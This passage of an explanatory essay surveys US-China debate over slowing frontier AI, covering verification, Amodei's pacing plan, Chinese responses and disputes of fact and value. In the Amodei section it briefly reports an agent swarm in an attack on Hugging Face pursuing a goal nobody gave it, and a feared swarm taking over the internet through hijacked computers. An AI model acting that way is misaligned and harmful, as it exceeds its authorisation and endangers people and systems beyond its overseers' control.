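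Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that even good inspection technology would not make either government want the deal. Friedman also objects to the plan's use of deliberately vulnerable data centres as a deterrent, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike give their owner time to think, whereas an exposed data centre could tempt one side to seize or destroy it during a false alarm. He also thinks the plan treats other countries as convenient locations for this equipment and overlooks their interests as sovereign states. He would prefer notifications, visits to declared civilian sites and shared tests for specific dangers.

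A political opening might come suddenly, which is a reason to develop verification technology before anyone expects a deal. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump to seek a halt directly from Xi after an AI accident that kills many people, but says the technology to verify a halt confidently does not yet exist. If he is right, a few years of work on inspection would be valuable even to people who think Plan A has no chance at present.

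*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes stricter limits than Plan A, which would first let AI reach the level of top human experts. The agreement would restrict training and dangerous research until developers could proceed safely, while keeping today's useful applications.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI has started to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how a swarm of agents could pursue a goal that nobody had given it. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two for safety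 research would greatly reduce the danger.

In Amodei's plan, independent evaluators first work inside each frontier company, with nearly the same access as employees, to check whether it follows its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries then agree on standards and a limit on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to bringing in such evaluators in September. By November it had begun working with them, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

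He would begin talks with China by seeking narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Later the two countries might agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify, and in his November essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

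Until there is a deal, Amodei would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop Chinese companies from renting compute abroad. He hopes to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which would give democracies room to slow down. On this point he is closer to McGuire than to the AI Futures Project. Anthropic has argued separately that Chinese laboratories lag because they are short of compute, and that they have stayed close by exploiting gaps in export controls and copying American models.

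Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not agree to slow down if this leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. McGuire, by contrast, expects a wide gap to push China towards limits. Both could be right if China would accept limits on the leader but not on its own attempt to catch up.

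Amodei's critics also see a security dilemma, in which measures that one state considers defensive look aggressive to another. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* made this objection to one of his earlier essays. Amodei can reply that a country without a lead cannot risk slowing down at all. But his company would gain from rules that weakened its Chinese competitors, so others should check his estimates of the danger and of China's likely behaviour.

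### What Beijing says it wants

Chinese officials support cooperation on safety in general terms. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", as AI Safety in China reports. Xi also called in November for keeping AI under human control.

Beijing responded very differently when Amodei proposed slowing AI while restricting China's access to chips. The commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The ministry treated a company executive's essay as American policy, although Trump had rejected a slowdown. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to hold it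 back. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion only days before an earlier call to slow down.

Beijing's best argument is that a limit on training would not be reciprocal. China would lose its chance to catch up, while the United States would keep both its lead and its chip controls. American officials would be unlikely to accept such terms if the positions were reversed. It is unclear from the commerce ministry's complaint how China would respond to a limit that came with equal access to chips.

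Washington could object that equal access would make cheating more dangerous, because China could take the chips, build stronger models and then ignore a promise that nobody could check. Beijing could reply that Washington can cut off future supplies, as it did with the H20, while China has no similar way to punish an American breach in AI. But China does have leverage outside AI through its rare earths, which have already forced Washington to bargain.

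Some Chinese scholars are more specific than their government about what the two countries could do. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and favours exchanges on testing, incident communication and practice exercises, held jointly or in parallel. She warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for an attack. But in September she pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so even scholars who support cooperation can distrust American proposals for it.

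Her colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the 2024 nuclear pledge to Britain, France and Russia. He also wants China and the United States to agree on more detailed red lines, because he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He reads the pledge more narrowly than Patricia Kim does, and his reading would permit the warning software that hers would rule out.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts exchanges on incidents and tests, but says China would not agree to "being folded passively into" rules that Washington alone wrote. She also wants developing countries to have a say. She thinks both sides can become less secure when each seeks safety through a technological lead, which is almost the reverse of McGuire's argument.

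These scholars do not speak for the Chinese government. Most of these remarks also date from around Trump's visit in May, when Beijing wanted the talks to go well, so they may make Chinese opinion seem more hopeful than it is.

### Disputes about facts

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. The size of the American lead depends partly on what people measure. McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind, while Trump's estimate is a year or more. The gap looks much wider in compute. McGuire estimates that in 2026 China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms, though that figure leaves out foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in compute fragile because of limited electricity, slow permits and political opposition.

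A lead in compute might not decide the competition. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and a race to human-level AI. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But China may be pursuing a different goal. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) reports that an expert from a leading Chinese university described AI very differently from the American story of a contest for superintelligence.

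Experts disagree even more about the danger. In a 2024 survey of AI researchers cited by Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 to 10 per cent, and the average was 15 to 20 per cent. These are opinions from before the incidents of 2026. Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with scale, but is not certain to arrive at all. A deal in 2029 would be late if Amodei is right about the next twelve months, but if the sceptics are right, governments have time to develop inspections and might not need a pause.

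People disagree about verification partly because they have different promises in mind. Jeremie Harris says the technology to verify a halt does not exist yet, and the AI Futures Project expects to need one or two years to build it, so both could be correct. McGuire makes the much stronger claim that no agreement could be verified. This is doubtful for DNA screening or a count of chips in a declared building, but more plausible for a ban on secret research or a rule about military software. Trials of inspection equipment in working data centres would show which promises can be verified.

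### Disputes about values

Two officials could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about a deal because they weigh the possible outcomes differently, and inspectors cannot settle which weighting is right. Suppose a limit would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent but raise the chance that a rival takes the lead from 10 to 20 per cent. An official who thinks a catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as losing the lead should accept the limit, and one who thinks it would be less than twice as bad should refuse.

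Much of the argument over Amodei's plan is about how much weight to give national advantage. He believes that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, so for him a safer world with China in the lead could still be a bad outcome. Chinese leaders have no reason to share that view, and a plan that depends on it will look hostile to them however well its inspections work.

People also differ in how much risk they will accept for the benefits of AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay also harms people, and someone who expects AI to cure many diseases may accept a risk that a more cautious person would refuse. National leaders would make that choice for people in every other country, most of whom are not represented at the talks.
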